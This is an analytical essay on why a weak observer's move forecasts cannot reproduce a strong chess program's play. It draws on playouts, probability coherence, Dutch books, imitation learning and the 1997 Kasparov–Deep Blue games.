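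Some improvement of this kind is always available when the gap is positive. Suppose the observer multiplies each q(x) by e<sup>βQ(x)</sup>, where β is a small positive number, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Moves with high playout values become more likely. The logarithm of the probability he gives to Deep Blue's actual move changes by

βQ(A) − log Σ q(x)e<sup>βQ(x)</sup>.

For small β, this is approximately β(Q(A) − W), where Q(A) − W is the move's advantage. If the advantages are positive on average, a small enough β therefore reduces his average surprise. His original forecasts left out something he could have calculated, even if they were perfectly calibrated.

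Experiments support the idea that search can improve move forecasts. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) took networks trained to imitate human chess and Go players and added a search for stronger moves, with a penalty for departing too far from the network's probabilities. The combination predicted human moves better than imitation alone, and it won more than 85% of its games against the imitating network. A forecaster can therefore become a much stronger player without its forecasts getting worse. But these experiments tested predictions of human moves, so they do not measure how much search would help a weak observer predict a far stronger program.

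Playouts can be informative even when a weak player makes the moves. Tesauro and Galperin (2025) tested this in backgammon in *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search*, which dates from 1996. Their program tried each legal move, had a fixed "base player" finish the game many times for both sides, and chose the move with the best average result. One base player, about as good as a human beginner, lost an average of 0.65 points per game to TD-Gammon, a strong program playing without looking ahead. With playouts, it lost 0.02 points per game. For a base player that moved at random, playouts cut the average loss per decision from 0.33 points to 0.13.

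The improvement takes a lot of computation. A typical backgammon position has about 20 legal moves, and the best ones often differ by only about 0.01 points, so Tesauro and Galperin needed 10,000 or more playouts per move to tell them apart. Even when their program dropped hopeless moves early, it needed about a million decisions by the base player to choose one move. They ran it on 16 to 32 processors of an IBM supercomputer.

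A human chess player could not come close to doing this. Distinguishing a playout value of 30% from one of 20% with reasonable confidence takes about 150 playouts of each move. If each playout lasts another 40 turns, the observer has to make 12,000 forecasts for the two moves, not counting the work of choosing his own replies. At one minute per forecast, that is 200 hours of work to improve his prediction of a single move. The number of playouts needed grows with the inverse square of the difference in value, so moves one percentage point apart need about 15,000 playouts each.

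The observer therefore does not run the playouts. He believes Deep Blue will win because of its record and its purpose, but with the computation he has, he cannot use that belief to improve his probabilities for its moves. If he could, sampling moves from the new probabilities would produce a stronger player, and playouts with that player might improve the forecast again. This leaves open whether unlimited computation would close the gap between his move probabilities and his belief about who will win.

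### Moves that Kasparov would never make

Yudkowsky wrote that his sampling player would sometimes make dreadful moves that the real Kasparov never would, such as opening by moving the pawn in front of the king's knight two squares. A reader objected that a calibrated observer would give such moves almost no probability, so the sampling player would not make them either, and that if it did make them by chance, the observer's probabilities must have been too high. Another reader thought Yudkowsky came close to contradicting himself, since he seemed to be sure that Kasparov would never play the move while giving it some probability.

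Anyone who knows that Kasparov never plays this opening should give it a probability very close to zero. But the objection holds only if the observer can recognise every terrible move, and a weak player cannot. Some of the moves that look bad to him are brilliant for reasons he has missed.

Suppose that, over many games, the observer gives a probability of 1% to each of 10,000 moves, and Kasparov plays 100 of them, so the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. His 100 moves are all strong, and they include queen sacrifices that the observer did not understand. Suppose also that 5,000 of the 9,900 moves he does not play would lose the game. If the sampling player faces the same positions, it will also play about 100 of the 10,000 moves, but it chooses them without regard to quality. On average, one of its moves will be a move that Kasparov played, and 50 will be losing moves.

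Kasparov's brilliant moves make 1% the right probability for the group as a whole. If the observer cut all 10,000 forecasts to 0.1% to stop the sampling player from blundering, he would expect Kasparov to play ten of these moves, but Kasparov would play 100. The observer would need to lower only the bad moves' probabilities, but he does not know which moves are bad. He can therefore be sure, without contradiction, that Kasparov will not play a losing move and still give 1% to a particular move that happens to lose, because he does not know that it loses.

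Some evidence suggests that brilliant moves do look bad to weaker players. In *Predicting User Perception of Move Brilliance in Chess*, Zaidi and Guerzhoy (2024) collected 820 moves that users of the chess site Lichess had marked as brilliant. They evaluated the moves with Leela Chess Zero, a very strong program, and with Maia, a program trained to play like humans of fairly modest strength. When Maia examined only ten positions, it rated the brilliant moves very poorly. Its ratings rose as it searched further but stayed well below Leela's. Zaidi and Guerzhoy also trained a network to predict which moves people would call brilliant. When they changed Maia's evaluation of a move to a guaranteed loss, the network's brilliance score rose by about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

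This supports only half of the argument. The study compared brilliant moves with good and unremarkable ones and left out moves users had marked as bad, so it did not test whether a weak player can tell a brilliant move from a blunder. Users may also call a move brilliant partly because it surprised them. Still, a weak player who gives low probabilities to moves that look bad will evidently also give low probabilities to many brilliant moves.

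A few blunders are enough to ruin the sampling player. If the observer gives four moves a 1% chance each, and two of them lose, the sampling player has a 2% chance of playing a losing move on that turn. Over 40 such turns, the chance that it plays at least one is 1 − 0.98<sup>40</sup>, or about 55%. The observer also has to be good enough to take advantage. Even a beginner can capture an undefended queen, but he may not notice a subtler mistake. Kasparov may play just as many moves that the observer considered unlikely, but Kasparov chose them for a reason, so they should worry the observer.

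### Is the sampling player only missing a plan?

Another reader suggested that the sampling player loses because it chooses each move separately. A good player might see several promising strategies in a position. The sampling player could make a move that serves one strategy and then a move that serves another, so that each move undoes what the last one achieved.

Suppose a player can win by attacking on either side of the board, but must make three consecutive moves on the same side. The agent picks a side at random and completes the attack. An observer who cannot tell from the board which attack is under way gives 50% to each side on every move. His probabilities are calibrated, but a player who sampled moves from them would make all three on the same side only a quarter of the time. A computer that picked one side at the start and kept to it would win every time.

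But a player does not need to remember a plan to play well. As another reader replied, most chess programs have no strategy that carries over from one move to the next, and they can still compete with the best human players. Some store earlier analysis, but mainly to avoid repeating calculations. Kakade and Langford also cite a well-known theoretical result that, in problems of the kind they study, some rule that depends only on the current state does as well as possible from every state. In chess, the state has to include a few facts not visible on the board, such as whether the king has moved and so can no longer castle. A player who could work out the best move from this information would not need to remember why he made his previous one.

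A plan would not have helped in the three-move example either, because the game ends after one move. The agent still wins every time, while the sampling player wins 38% of the time. In the series of ten positions, knowing the winning move in one position doesn't help find it in the next, so a sampling player that kept to a consistent strategy would still have to guess the right move ten times.

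## Would an observer with unlimited computation have the same gap?

In chess, an observer with unlimited computation would expect the sampling player to do exactly as well as Deep Blue. According to Arbital, the difference in expectations is "only possible due to your lack of logical omniscience", because the observer cannot follow his own forecasts through to the end of the game. Yudkowsky gave the same reason in 2008, saying he had no joint probability distribution over entire games, meaning a probability for every possible game. This explanation is right for chess, under conditions that neither text states, but it does not explain the gap in the drive to the airport.

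### From single moves to whole games

By the *chain rule*, the probability of a series of events is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. For the moves m₁, m₂, …, mₙ of a complete game,

P(m₁, m₂, …, mₙ) = P(m₁) × P(m₂ | m₁) × … × P(mₙ | m₁, …, mₙ₋₁).

Suppose the observer watches Deep Blue play somebody else and has a coherent probability for every possible game. The sampling player then replaces Deep Blue, drawing each move from the observer's probabilities for Deep Blue's move given all the moves so far. The probability of a game is the product of the probabilities of its moves, each given the moves before it. If the opponent replies to each line of play as before, these probabilities stay the same, so every complete game is as likely as it was with Deep Blue. A complete game also determines who won, if we count resignation as a move.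 The observer can therefore add up the probabilities of the games Deep Blue would win, and the total is also the sampling player's chance of winning.

Take a game in which the agent makes two moves, each left or right, and wins only by playing left and then right. An observer who has worked this out might think the agent has a 96% chance of playing left first, and a 99% chance of playing right after that. The observer must then give the agent a 0.96 × 0.99 = 95% chance of winning. The sampling player plays left first 96% of the time and follows it with right 99% of the time, so it also wins 95% of its games.

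This agrees with the covariance formula. In the three-move position, an observer with unlimited computation would know which move wins. The value of each move would therefore be a fixed number for that observer, and a fixed number has zero covariance with anything.

The observer does not need to know Deep Blue's program. If he thinks it could be any of several, his probability for a game is a weighted average over them, and the chain rule applies to that average too. Kuhn's theorem of 1953 is a general result of this kind in game theory. It shows that a player who randomises separately at each turn can produce each game with the same probability as a player who picks a complete plan at random before the game and follows it, as long as neither forgets anything during play. The observer's uncertainty about the program is like the random choice of a plan, and the sampling player randomises turn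 by turn.

An observer with unlimited computation could still be unsure of Deep Blue's moves while being sure of the result. If a position has five winning moves and he does not know which one Deep Blue prefers, he may give each 20% and be certain that Deep Blue will win. But the sampling player will win too. Only an observer with limited computation can expect different results from two players to whom he gives the same move probabilities.

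For logic in general, no computer, however fast, could meet Arbital's standard. As *thoughts on logical dutch book arguments* points out, no computable function can assign probability 1 to every tautology and 0 to every contradiction. Chess is easier because its drawing rules limit how long a game can last, so there are finitely many games. A finite calculation would be enough to meet the standard, although nobody could ever carry it out.

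### Where the weak observer is inconsistent

Suppose the observer of the two-move game has not worked out which sequence wins. He is 95% sure the agent will win, because of its record, but at each turn he would give left and right 50% each. His move forecasts give each of the four sequences a probability of 25%. Only one sequence wins, so they imply a 25% chance of a win.

Each forecast obeys the laws of probability on its own, but the forecasts he would make during the game are inconsistent with his belief before it. If he gives a win 95% and a win requires left and then right, he should give left at least 95%, and he should give right at least 95% after seeing left. When the time comes to forecast each move, he would instead say 50%.

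The same thing happens in chess. Suppose the observer gives Deep Blue a 95% chance of winning, but his move forecasts, multiplied out over all possible games, imply only 5%. Then in some positions the probabilities he announces will not fit his belief about the result. He cannot find these positions by adding up all the games, because there are far too many.

Even if the observer learns that his beliefs are inconsistent, he will not know which move forecasts to change. In the two-move game, he could make his beliefs consistent by lowering his probability of a win from 95% to 25%. But if the agent does win 95% of the time, he would be replacing a good forecast with a bad one.

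### Who could win money from him?

A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that each look fair to the person who accepts them but together guarantee that he loses money. Philosophers use such bets to argue that degrees of belief should obey the axioms of probability. One of these axioms requires certainty about tautologies, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*.

The bets can also be spread over time. Talbott (2008) gives an example in *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology* of three bets that together lose two cents in every possible case, although the third cannot be made at the same time as the first two. The philosopher David Lewis showed that anyone who plans to revise his beliefs other than by adopting his earlier conditional probabilities can be offered a series of bets like this, which guarantees him a loss.

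In the two-move game, a bettor sells the observer a ticket that pays £100 if the agent wins. The price is £95, which is fair by the observer's own estimate. The bettor then stakes £25 of this money on left at even odds, which are fair by the observer's forecast. If the agent plays left, the bet returns £50, and the bettor stakes all of it on right at the next turn, again at even odds.

| Agent's moves | Bettor's £25 becomes | Ticket pays the observer | Bettor's overall profit |
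|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right | £100 | £100 | £70 |
| Left, left | £0 | £0 | £70 |
| Right, then either | £0 | £0 | £70 |

The same scheme would work in chess. The bettor sells the ticket for £95 and puts £5 of that into a fund, which is £100 times the sampling player's chance of winning. He bets the fund on each move at the observer's odds so that it always equals £100 times the sampling player's chance from the new position. The fund reaches £100 if Deep Blue wins, which pays for the ticket, and falls to zero if it does not, so the bettor keeps the other £90 either way.

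But to choose his stakes, the bettor must know the sampling player's chance of winning after every possible move. To work this out, he would need the observer's forecasts for all the positions that could follow and enough computing power to combine them. Another weak player could not do this. Even in the two-move game, someone who did not know the winning sequence could not tell whether to bet on left or right.

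The observer does not see a certain loss in these bets either. As far as he knows, the winning sequence might be right and then left. If it were, and the agent played it, the bettor would lose his £25 and pay £100 on the ticket, for an overall loss of £30. By the observer's own probabilities, the set of bets is fair.

Whether the observer is irrational depends on which possibilities we count. *Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Pettigrew, 2020) builds on Ian Hacking's 1967 suggestion. On this view, a choice is irrational if some alternative would be better in every world the person has not yet ruled out by observation or reasoning. The observer has not ruled out a world in which playing right and then left wins, even though the rules of the game make that world impossible. Only the bettor has ruled it out, so only he can see that the loss is certain.

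This verdict seems fair for a chess player, who could not do the missing calculation in a lifetime. It is less favourable to the observer of the two-move game if he had £70 at stake and could have found the winning sequence in a minute.

Philosophers also disagree about how much a loss spread over time can prove about the observer's rationality, though the bettor makes his £70 either way. *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* (2014) objects that, on the usual understanding, the same kind of argument would support the reflection principle, which requires people to trust the probabilities they expect to hold later. Someone who expects to be drunk this evening has good reason not to trust the probabilities they will hold then. Gallow (2019), in an abstract listed on PhilArchive, adds that the theorems behind these arguments need substantial assumptions about what evidence a person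 might receive. Chess is a favourable case because each turn produces exactly one legal move, which everyone sees.

### Forecasts that ignore the earlier moves

The chain rule requires the probability of each move given all the moves before it. Arbital's sampling player instead draws from the probabilities that the observer would assign "from the same chess position". An observer who forecasts from the position alone does not see how well the player has been playing, so he can have a gap even with unlimited computation.

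Suppose the agent is equally likely to be strong or weak and needs two right moves to win. A strong agent always finds the right move, and a weak one finds it half the time. The strong agent therefore always wins and the weak one wins 25% of the time, so the observer should give the agent a (100% + 25%)/2 = 62.5% chance of winning. If the observer ignores the earlier moves, he gives the right move a 75% probability in any single position. A sampling player that uses this probability at both turns wins only 0.75² = 56.25% of the time.

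The difference comes from using the earlier move as evidence of the agent's strength. After one right move, the probability that the agent is strong rises from 1/2 to 2/3, because a strong agent is twice as likely as a weak one to make that move. The next move is then right with probability 2/3 + (1/3 × 1/2) = 5/6. A sampling player that uses this forecast wins with probability 0.75 × 5/6 = 0.625, the same as the agent.

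The error grows with the length of the game. If the agent needs ten right moves, it wins just over 50% of the time, since it almost always wins if it is strong and almost never if it is weak. A sampling player that makes each right move with probability 0.75 wins only about 5.6% of the time. In the similar case of the player who attacks on one side of the board, an observer who remembers the first move can predict the side of the next two, so a sampling player that uses those forecasts will always complete the attack.

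The reader who imagined Kasparov playing against his own forecasts proposed collecting those forecasts by showing him positions without the earlier moves. A position is enough to choose a good move, but forecasting an unfamiliar player's move also requires knowing how good the player is, and the earlier moves are evidence of that.

### An agent that has seen the coin

A gap can also arise when computation makes no difference. Suppose an agent sees the result of a coin toss and then has to call heads or tails. The observer has not seen the coin, so he gives each call a probability of 50%. He knows that the agent will always be right and that a sampling player will be right half the time. Unlimited computation would not help him, because nothing he knows determines how the coin landed. The chain rule still gives the right probabilities for the calls, but the calls alone no longer determine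 who wins.

The agent in this example beats the sampling player because it has seen the coin, and a child who had seen it would do the same. Without seeing the coin, even a supercomputer would do no better than chance.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, analyse the same situation with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A program that has learned from records of the expert's choices gives each box a 50% chance of being opened, and once the expert opens one, it predicts the prize with certainty. Both predictions are correct. But if the program picks a box by sampling from its own forecast and then treats the pick as the expert's, it again predicts the prize with certainty, when the real chance is 50%.

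Ortega and colleagues correct the error by treating the program's own choice as an *intervention*, an action that carries no information about where the prize is. The chess observer already reasons this way about the sampling player's random moves.

In the strong-or-weak example, the sampling player matched the agent by treating its own earlier moves as if the agent had made them. When the agent has hidden information, the same method can make an early mistake persist. Ortega and colleagues showed this with five slot-machine arms, one of which paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. Their expert chose the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. An imitator that did not know which arm was best then played twenty rounds by sampling.

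In three runs, the imitator treated its own past choices as evidence of what the expert knew and tended to repeat them. In one, it chose the same poor arm nineteen times and never tried the best one. In three other runs, it treated its choices as interventions and learned only from the payouts, and in the last five rounds it chose the best arm nearly every time. Six runs are only an illustration, but the reason for the difference is clear. The imitator can learn about an arm from its payouts, but not from having picked it at random.

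Researchers meet this problem when they train machines to imitate people. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) describes drone recordings of highway traffic that do not show the tail light of the car in front, which the human driver can see. Suppose the light comes on in 10% of the moments that look identical from the air, and the driver brakes at exactly those moments. A program that copied the recorded frequencies perfectly would also brake 10% of the time, but at random, so it would miss 90% of the occasions when it needed to brake.

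A hidden fact gives the agent this kind of advantage only if the agent can see it. If nobody has looked at the coin, the agent also calls it correctly only half the time, and there is no gap. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) separates hidden factors that the expert observes from those the expert does not.

### The airport and the chessboard

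The drive to the airport is more like the coin than like chess, because the passenger can't work out where the streets lead by reasoning alone. Even with unlimited computation, he could give each option at a junction one chance in three and still be sure that his friend will reach the airport. A driver who picked turns at random with those probabilities would still almost certainly get lost.

If the passenger has a map and unlimited computation, he can find the fifty routes that lead to the airport. He still cannot predict every turn if he doesn't know which route his friend will take. But if his forecast at each junction accounts for the turns so far, he will give no probability to a turn that leaves all fifty routes, so the sampling driver will arrive every time. The chess player is like a passenger who has the map but no time to study it.

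The thermostat also has an advantage in information rather than computation, because it measures the room's temperature. So does the agent that can tell the three unlabelled buttons apart.

Another of Yudkowsky's readers suggested treating the chess puzzle as a problem of asymmetric information, in which one side knows something the other does not. The reader added that the usual Dutch book arguments then fail, because someone who may be facing a better-informed bettor can protect himself only by refusing some bets. Such a person would set one price for buying a ticket and a higher price for selling it, and refuse to trade at prices in between.

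Yudkowsky replied that such a person would miss combinations of bets that are certain to make money. Both points hold in the two-move game. If the observer keeps his 95% belief in a win, he must charge at least 97.5p for a £1 ticket on either move, since 0.975² is about 0.95. If he charged much less, the bettor would be certain to profit. But if two strangers each offered him 60p, one for a £1 ticket on left and the other for a £1 ticket on right, he would refuse them both, even though selling both tickets would bring in £1.20 and he would pay out only £1.

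The reader's model describes the observer's state of mind well. In the three-move position, the observer treats the identity of the winning move as he would a hidden coin, and the covariance formula is the same for both. But the model leaves out a difference in how the gap could be removed. The chess observer could remove it by thinking for long enough, whereas the observer of the coin has to look at the coin.

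A coin flip and a chess game also differ in which bets can beat the forecast. Someone who has seen the coin can profit by choosing which side to bet on, but nobody can list bets in advance that beat the 50% forecast however the coin lands. In chess, a bettor with enough computation can list such bets before the first move.

Arbital's claim therefore needs conditions. Apart from any limit on his computation, an observer must expect the same result from the agent and the sampling player if

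- his forecast for each move takes account of all the earlier moves,
- the complete record of moves determines the result, and
- the agent has no relevant information that he lacks.

Under these conditions, the observer can expect different results only if his move forecasts are inconsistent with his belief about the outcome, and with unlimited computation he could make them consistent.

Chess against Deep Blue comes close to meeting all three. Any stored analysis of openings is not hidden information, because an observer with unlimited computation could derive it from the rules. Private records of an opponent's habits would be, since a move's chance of success depends partly on how that opponent will reply. An observer who already knows he is watching Deep Blue learns almost nothing new about its strength from the earlier moves. So nearly all of his gap comes from what he could not calculate.

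## What should an unexpected move tell the observer?

An unexpected move by Deep Blue should make the observer expect a worse result for himself, while the same move by the sampling player should make him expect to win sooner. He gave the move the same low probability in both cases, but according to Arbital, Deep Blue probably saw something good that he missed, while the sampling player probably just drew a move that he had rightly rated as poor. So the observer can't tell who is winning from surprise alone. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that an opponent who picks moves at random also keeps surprising the observer, and each surprise makes him more confident of winning.

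### A choice between two moves

Suppose the agent must choose between two moves, a and b. Move a gives it a 0.6 chance of winning. Move b starts a combination that gives it a 0.9 chance if the combination works and 0.3 if it does not. The observer has not worked the combination out and thinks it has a 20% chance of working, so he values b at 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42. The agent can see whether the combination works and plays b only if it does. The observer therefore assigns a probability of 80% to move a and 20% to move b, and the sampling player draws its move with those probabilities.

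| Chance of winning, in the observer's view | Before the move | After a | After b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Sampling player | 0.564 | 0.60 | 0.42 |

Move b raises the agent's chance of winning from 0.66 to 0.9, because the agent would not have played it unless the combination worked. When the sampling player plays b, the move is no evidence about the combination, so the observer still values it at 0.42. He is pleased to see it because he had expected 0.564.

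The expected move has the opposite effect. When the agent plays a, the observer learns that the combination does not work, so his estimate of the agent's chance of winning falls from 0.66 to 0.6. His estimate of the chance of winning with b also falls, from 0.42 to 0.3, although nobody played it. When the sampling player plays a, the observer learns nothing about b.

### What the choice reveals about the other moves

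If Deep Blue plays z, its search must have rated z above every other move. If the observer expected x, then either x is worse than he thought or z is better. According to Arbital, either explanation is possible, but the second is more likely when he had thought z very unlikely, since z had to beat all the other moves as well as x.

What an unexpected move tells the observer depends on how many good alternatives the agent had. Suppose the observer thinks a quiet retreat gives the agent a 0.3 chance of winning, but allows a 2% chance that the true figure is 0.95. The only alternative is a capture, which gives a 0.9 chance of winning, or 0.1 if it falls into a trap. The observer puts the probability of a trap at 20%. The agent will retreat if the retreat is strong or the capture is a trap, which happens about 22% of the time. The retreat is strong in only 9% of those cases, so seeing it lowers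 the observer's estimate of the agent's chance of winning from 0.78 to 0.36, even though the agent never makes a mistake.

Now suppose there are five such captures, each with an independent 20% chance of being a trap. All five fail only about once in 3,000 positions, so if the agent retreats, the retreat has a 98% chance of being strong, and the agent's chance of winning rises from 0.90 to 0.94. But if a single trap would defeat all five captures, the extra captures make no difference, and the retreat again lowers the agent's chance of winning.

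So Arbital's contrast usually holds in a position with several independent good moves, but it can fail when one hidden problem spoils all of them. If a strong opponent declines a capture that looks free, the observer also has reason to search for a trap, and may find something he would not otherwise have looked for.

### An opponent that makes mistakes

So far the agent has always chosen the better move. Suppose instead that it picks the worse one with probability e, whether or not the combination works. It then plays b in two cases:

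- the combination works and the agent chooses correctly, with probability 0.2(1 − e), or
- the combination fails and the agent chooses wrongly, with probability 0.8e.

Move a is always worth 0.6, so b is good news for the agent only if the observer, having seen it, values it at more than 0.6. Since 0.6 is halfway between 0.3 and 0.9, the combination must be more likely to work than to fail. That requires

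0.2(1 − e) > 0.8e, or e < 0.2.

| Error rate e | Probability of b | Chance that b works, once played | Agent's chance before the move | Agent's chance after b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 100% | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 26% | 69% | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| 0.2 | 32% | 50% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 38% | 37% | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 20% | 0.51 | 0.42 |

An agent with an error rate of 0.5 is choosing at random, so its choice is no evidence about the combination.

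The threshold equals the observer's original probability that the combination works, because b would gain as much by working as it would lose by failing. More generally, let p be that probability, and let a be worth m, with b worth h if it works and l if it fails. Then b is good news while

e/(1 − e) < p(h − m) / [(1 − p)(m − l)].

If a failed combination lost the game outright, l would be 0 instead of 0.3, and the threshold would fall from 20% to about 11%. With the original values, the threshold would be 1% if the observer had thought the combination only 1% likely to work. The more implausible a move looks, the more reliable the opponent has to be before the move counts as good.

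The observer usually does not know e and must estimate it from the same moves. Suppose he thinks the agent is equally likely to be perfect or to be choosing at random. A perfect agent plays b 20% of the time and a random one 50%, so seeing b lowers the probability that the agent is perfect from 1/2 to 2/7. The combination now has a 3/7 chance of working, and the agent's chance of winning falls from 0.585 to 0.557. If the combination works, the probability that the agent is perfect rises to 2/3, and if it fails, that probability falls to zero.

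An observer who starts out 95% sure that the agent is perfect draws a very different conclusion from the same move. His estimate of the agent's chance of winning rises from 0.65 to 0.84, while his confidence that it is perfect falls from 95% to 88%. If the agent made four such moves in a row in separate positions, and he could not tell whether any of them had worked, his confidence would fall to about one third. A perfect agent should surprise him this way only one time in five, so a long run of surprises suggests that he has misjudged either the agent or the positions.

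### Deferring to a better analyst

Philosophers study a similar problem called deference, which means adopting another person's opinion as one's own. *Two mistakes about credence and chance* (Hall, 2004) distinguishes two kinds of expert to whom one should defer. A *database expert* has more evidence, and an *analyst expert* is better at evaluating shared evidence. The friend driving to the airport is a database expert because he knows the streets. Deep Blue is an analyst expert because it sees the same board as the observer but evaluates it better.

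Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) shows how an observer should defer to an expert when he has evidence the expert lacks. Suppose a weather forecaster gives rain a 5% chance, but you have secretly been seeding the clouds. If you trust her judgment, you should adopt the probability she would give if she knew about the seeding, not her 5%. Similarly, a spectator who knows that Deep Blue's opponent always misplays rook endings should ask how the program would rate its moves with that information.

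Elga also describes a forecaster who has plenty of information but is too drunk to respond to it properly. In Hall's terms, she is still a good database but no longer a good analyst. The error rate e measures this failure of analysis, which a perfect view of the board does not prevent.

Unlike a forecaster, who normally states a probability, Deep Blue only shows which move it prefers. Dorst and colleagues proposed a principle in 2021, called *Total Trust*, that suits this limited evidence. *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) restates it. You totally trust an expert about a quantity X if, for every t, your estimate of X would be at least t after learning only that her estimate is at least t. Let X be the value of b minus the value of a. An agent that chooses b shows that its estimate of X is at least zero, so an observer who totally trusts it must think b at least as good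 as a. In the two-move example, the observer can totally trust the agent only if e is at most 0.2. Above that rate, he may still learn from the agent's choice but should not adopt its ranking.

Elga thinks that complete deference is rarely reasonable. If his forecaster were confident of snow tomorrow, he would believe her, but if she were confident that it would rain eggplants, he would conclude that she was crazy. Applying the threshold leads to the same conclusion, because even an excellent forecaster is far more likely to be crazy than it is to rain eggplants.

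A weak player can avoid using this reasoning to dismiss every move he dislikes by deciding before the game how often a strong player would surprise him. He can then count a surprise against his opponent only to the extent that weaker players would produce it more often than strong ones. Elga warns against a similar mistake in a case where two equally good judges disagree about which horse won a race. If each disagreement made you 70% sure that you were right, you would gradually collect evidence that you were the better judge merely by disagreeing, which Elga considers absurd.

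### Deep Blue's rook move in 1997

On 3 May 1997, in the first game of the rematch, Kasparov had a winning position when Deep Blue moved a rook to d1 on its 44th turn. Kasparov advanced a pawn, and Deep Blue's team resigned. According to a popular story, a software fault produced the rook move, but Kasparov took it as evidence of extraordinary foresight and never recovered.

The fault is well supported. Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of the machine's designers, described it in his book *Behind Deep Blue*, which a participant quotes in a forum discussion with the chess programmer Robert Hyatt, *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?* According to Hsu, Deep Blue had selected a rook move to f5, which would have prolonged the game, but played the instantly losing move instead. The fault involved the program's time management and had already made a smaller version of the machine give up a pawn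 for no reason in a training game. A colleague fixed it that night. Another designer, Murray Campbell, gave a matching account to Stephanie Foo in the radio report *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue* (2014), recalling that the machine was calculating a move that would delay defeat and switched to a different one at the last second.

The evidence that Kasparov was impressed is much weaker and comes mainly from the statistician Nate Silver's book *The Signal and the Noise*. According to Collins's (2017) summary of the story in *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking*, Kasparov inferred that Deep Blue could foresee checkmate 20 or more moves ahead and was trying to delay it. Andy Boyd, of the University of Houston, quotes Silver as saying that Kasparov took the move for "a sign of superior intelligence". Campbell, who was not there, told Foo he had heard that Kasparov's team stayed up that night looking for the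 logic behind the move.

Kasparov has denied the story twice. In 2014 his aide Mig Greengard told Foo that Kasparov called the story ridiculous and said the move had no effect on his later play. According to Collins, Kasparov wrote in his 2017 book that he had dismissed the move as the sort of inexplicable one computers make when they are losing. These denials came many years later, and he had an obvious interest in making them, but an account from soon after the match supports him. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, by Schaeffer and Plaat, describes him as exuberant after the first game and does not mention the rook move. It also quotes a statement he made about a week after the match, in which he called the second game decisive and said it had left "a scar in my memory".

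Later retellings confuse the two games. An article in TIME suggests that the fault produced the move that made Kasparov suspect cheating, but that move came in the second game. Finley, in *Wired* in 2012, links the fault to grandmaster Yasser Seirawan's remark about a refined move "of defending while ahead", but Deep Blue was not ahead in the first game when it moved the rook to d1.

The inference in Silver's story is natural, whether or not Kasparov made it. If Deep Blue never chose a worse move over a better one, its rejection of f5 would mean that f5 was no better than a move that lost at once, and its search must have found the reason. Another participant in the forum discussion noticed that Hyatt, who at first did not believe the fault had occurred, had suggested something similar. Hyatt thought the rook move might have been the best Deep Blue could find, which would have required an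 extremely deep search. He accepted the fault after seeing the quotations from Hsu's book, but still rejected the idea that it had unsettled Kasparov.

Deep Blue's designers had seen the fault before, so they could attribute an absurd move to it. Someone who didn't know about the fault would have assumed a much lower error rate and might reasonably have looked for a hidden purpose. Even so, the position was a poor test of the machine's strength, because every move lost and choosing the wrong one made almost no difference. The move also ended the game sooner, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to delay defeat.

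### The draw Kasparov missed

The second game offers better evidence that Kasparov was too impressed by Deep Blue. On its 37th turn, the machine played a bishop to e4 instead of making an attractive queen move. Greengard told Foo that Kasparov had set a trap that computers usually fell for. Kasparov could not believe that a machine had found such a good move, so he took it as evidence about who his opponent was and suggested that people might have been choosing Deep Blue's moves.

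The program's calculations are enough to explain the move, without assuming that a human intervened. Schaeffer and Plaat report that Deep Blue spent about 15 minutes on it instead of its usual three. According to the log that Hyatt quotes, its score for the queen move fell from 55 to 32 as it searched further, while the bishop move scored 37. So there was a good reason for the surprising move, and Kasparov was right to think that the machine had found something.

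But later in the game, Deep Blue made a mistake that would have let Kasparov draw by perpetual check, an endless series of checks that the other side cannot escape. Kasparov resigned instead, and his team told him about the draw over lunch the next day. Greengard said Kasparov had assumed the computer would never allow a perpetual check, and that he would have tried for one against a human. Campbell had a similar theory but admitted he did not know whether it was true.

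If they are right, Kasparov inferred from Deep Blue's move that no draw existed. That would have been reasonable for a short sequence of checks, which the program could calculate reliably. But the drawing line was slightly longer than Deep Blue could search, so the program allowed the draw without detecting it.

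## What happens when real chess and Go programs are used as the test?

Programmers have built many players that resemble the sampling player. They train a neural network on recorded games to give each legal move a probability, then have it sample its moves from those probabilities. A network trained to predict a strong program's moves plays much worse than that program. But a network trained to predict weak human players' moves can beat all of those players if it always plays the most probable move.

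### Predicting human moves

AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, contained a network of this kind. Silver and colleagues described it that year in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*. They trained it on about 30 million positions from strong players' games on an internet server, and in 57% of test positions the move it rated most likely was the one the human had played. They then trained a copy to win games against earlier versions of itself. When neither network searched ahead, the copy beat the original in more than 80% of their games, so a network that predicted experts well still had a lot of room to improve at winning.

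The Maia programs, which began in 2020, imitate ordinary chess players. The first version used a separate network for each range of ratings. Maia-2 (2024) is a single network that takes both players' ratings as inputs, and *Playing Dumb* (2026) describes its aim as matching human play at a given level, mistakes included. (Chess ratings run from roughly 500 for weak players to 3000 for the strongest people, though the numbers depend on who plays in the pool.)

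In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) introduced Maia-3, a program that predicts the chess moves people play. They trained it on fast games played on Lichess between January 2023 and July 2025 and tested it on 884,049 positions from 2022. It matched the human move 57.1% of the time, against 52.0% for Maia-2 and 51.6% for the original Maia. The previous best was 55.9%, by Allie, which also searched ahead. *Matilda* (2026) calls Maia-3 the most accurate predictor of human chess moves and names a network built for the program KataGo as its counterpart in Go.

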